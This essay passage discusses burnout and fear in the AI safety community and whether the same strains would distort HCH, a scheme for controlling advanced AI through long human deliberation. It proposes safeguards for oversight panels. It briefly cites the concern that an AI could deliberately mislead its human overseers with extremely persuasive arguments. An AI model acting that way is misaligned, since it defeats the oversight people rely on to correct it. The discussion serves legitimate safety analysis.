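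One reader of *Consider chilling out in 2028* concluded that people should rest more now and work harder as the end gets near, unless they already think it is less than two years away. Another had worked about as hard as he could since 2015, and thought he would do much the same whether his timelines shortened by five years or lengthened by fifteen. Cases like his are a reason not to assume that frightening forecasts affect everyone's decisions.

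Emergencies can also attract people by making every choice easy, as a reader of Salamon's post realised about himself. A researcher who feels this pull may prefer an urgent project to an important one because it spares her from having to choose. Salamon suggested looking at how people live to see whether taking AI risk seriously has been good for them. It probably has if it has led someone to keep up friendships, exercise and try difficult new research. Someone who lives on stimulants and has no time to read a textbook is using up abilities that she will need later.

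Salamon's own experience suggests that careful decisions can go wrong as well as hasty ones. Around 2016 she badly wanted to try for a child, but she decided to wait because she had short timelines and thought she could contribute to AI safety. She examined her feelings at length and consulted everyone nearby who might have insight. Most of them thought her decision sound, both then and a few years later. After a while she sank into what she called "bleached out depression", found it hard to care about anything, and had great difficulty seeing the connection to her decision. In this case the decision seems to have caused the distress, and friends in the same circles did not notice the problem.

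Valentine accuses the community more broadly of spending about two decades trying to frighten people into action, and he thinks frightened people lose their grip on ordinary morality. He has seen members deceive others about a project's purpose and excuse it by the importance of the goal, and he says he isn't blameless himself. He also suspects that much of the community's work sped AI up, and argues that CFAR's main contribution may have been to help inspire Elon Musk to create OpenAI. If so, CFAR achieved the opposite of what it wanted, but fear wasn't necessarily to blame, because a calm person in 2015 might also have thought that a new nonprofit lab would make AI safer.

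Correct beliefs can also lead to a bad plan when everyone acts on them separately. Another participant imagined funders who all rightly believe that human-level AI will probably arrive within ten years. If each pays only for projects that would help by then, nobody funds work that would matter if AI took thirty. Calm funders could make this mistake too, but people who feel they are in an emergency are probably less inclined to ask what others are neglecting.

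Worry about burnout can also make it harder to think clearly. Rob Bensinger of MIRI liked Salamon's post but complained that similar advice often relies on pleasant words such as "healthy" and "grounded" instead of an argument. He thought many people needed to hear nearly the opposite, that they were asking too little of themselves. Salamon suspected that some readers had upvoted her post to take a stand against burnout. She didn't want that, because people find it hard to discuss a cause openly once they treat it as sacred.

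### Would long deliberation go wrong in the same way?

Some proposals for keeping advanced AI under control depend on a great deal of human thought. If thinking about catastrophe for years has damaged this community's judgement, the thinking those proposals depend on might be damaged in the same way.

One of the best known is HCH, which Paul Christiano described in 2016. The name is a recursive acronym for "Humans Consulting HCH". A person has, say, an hour to answer a hard question and can put smaller questions to copies of herself. Each copy also has an hour and can consult further copies, and the answers pass back up the tree until the first person can reply. If everyone asks ten questions and there are four levels below the first person, 11,111 people work for an hour each, which adds up to about five and a half years of full-time work. HCH is an ideal, since nobody can copy people like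 this, but Christiano hoped to train AI systems to give roughly the answers that such a tree would give.

In 2018 Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has written about AI risk for many years, argued that humans have safety problems too. AI systems often fail when they meet something very different from their training data. Similarly, people developed their values in a narrow range of circumstances, and an AI could lead them astray, by accident or on purpose, with strange new options or extremely persuasive arguments. HCH is exposed to this problem because it relies on human judgement at every step.

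The AI safety community's experience counts against HCH only if several other things are also true. The community may look like a real-life trial of HCH because its members thought hard about an unfamiliar danger for years, many became distressed, and a few small groups ended up with very strange beliefs.

For long thought about catastrophe to distort people's judgement about AI, it would have to cause the harm seen in this community, and that harm would have to affect their conclusions as well as their wellbeing. The harm has many other possible causes, including insecure grants, long hours and loneliness, and, in the best-documented severe breakdown, lost sleep and drugs. Nobody has tested whether the harm affects people's conclusions in this community.

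The people in the scheme would also have to be under similar pressure. Conditions inside HCH would be very different, but a panel of real people who spent years deciding what an advanced AI is allowed to do would face many of the same strains.

| Condition | AI safety community | A copy inside HCH | A long-running panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income may depend on holding certain views | Often | No | Possibly |
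| Colleagues reward alarm or calm with status | Yes | No | Yes |
| Friends and partners work on the same problem | Often | No | Possibly, after a few years |
| Time spent under strain | Years | An hour | Years |
| People with different views check the work | Sometimes | No | If the organisers arrange it |

Nobody inside HCH would lose a grant or a flatmate for giving an unpopular answer, and an hour is too short for a copy to burn out. But each copy would begin with whatever the original person already felt, so if that researcher was exhausted, all 11,111 copies in the tree would be too.

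Finally, the scheme would have to miss the mistakes that distress causes, and HCH could miss more of them than the community does. Suppose one person in twenty panics at a certain kind of question and answers it wrongly. If three people chosen at random vote on it, the majority will be wrong only about 0.7% of the time. If the three voters are copies of one randomly chosen person, they will all be wrong 5% of the time. Members of the AI safety community disagree about nearly everything, and critics such as Hamiel tell them when they sound absurd, whereas copies of one person have the same blind spots and nobody else to consult.

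The community's troubles are therefore weak evidence against HCH, but they are more useful as a guide to setting up a panel. Its organisers could guarantee members' pay whatever they conclude, choose people who don't already know one another, and publish their reasoning for outsiders to criticise. They could also ask anyone who resigns for a final opinion, so that departures don't change the verdict without anyone noticing. These measures would not solve Wei Dai's problem, because a sufficiently persuasive AI could also mislead people who were calm, independent and well rested.
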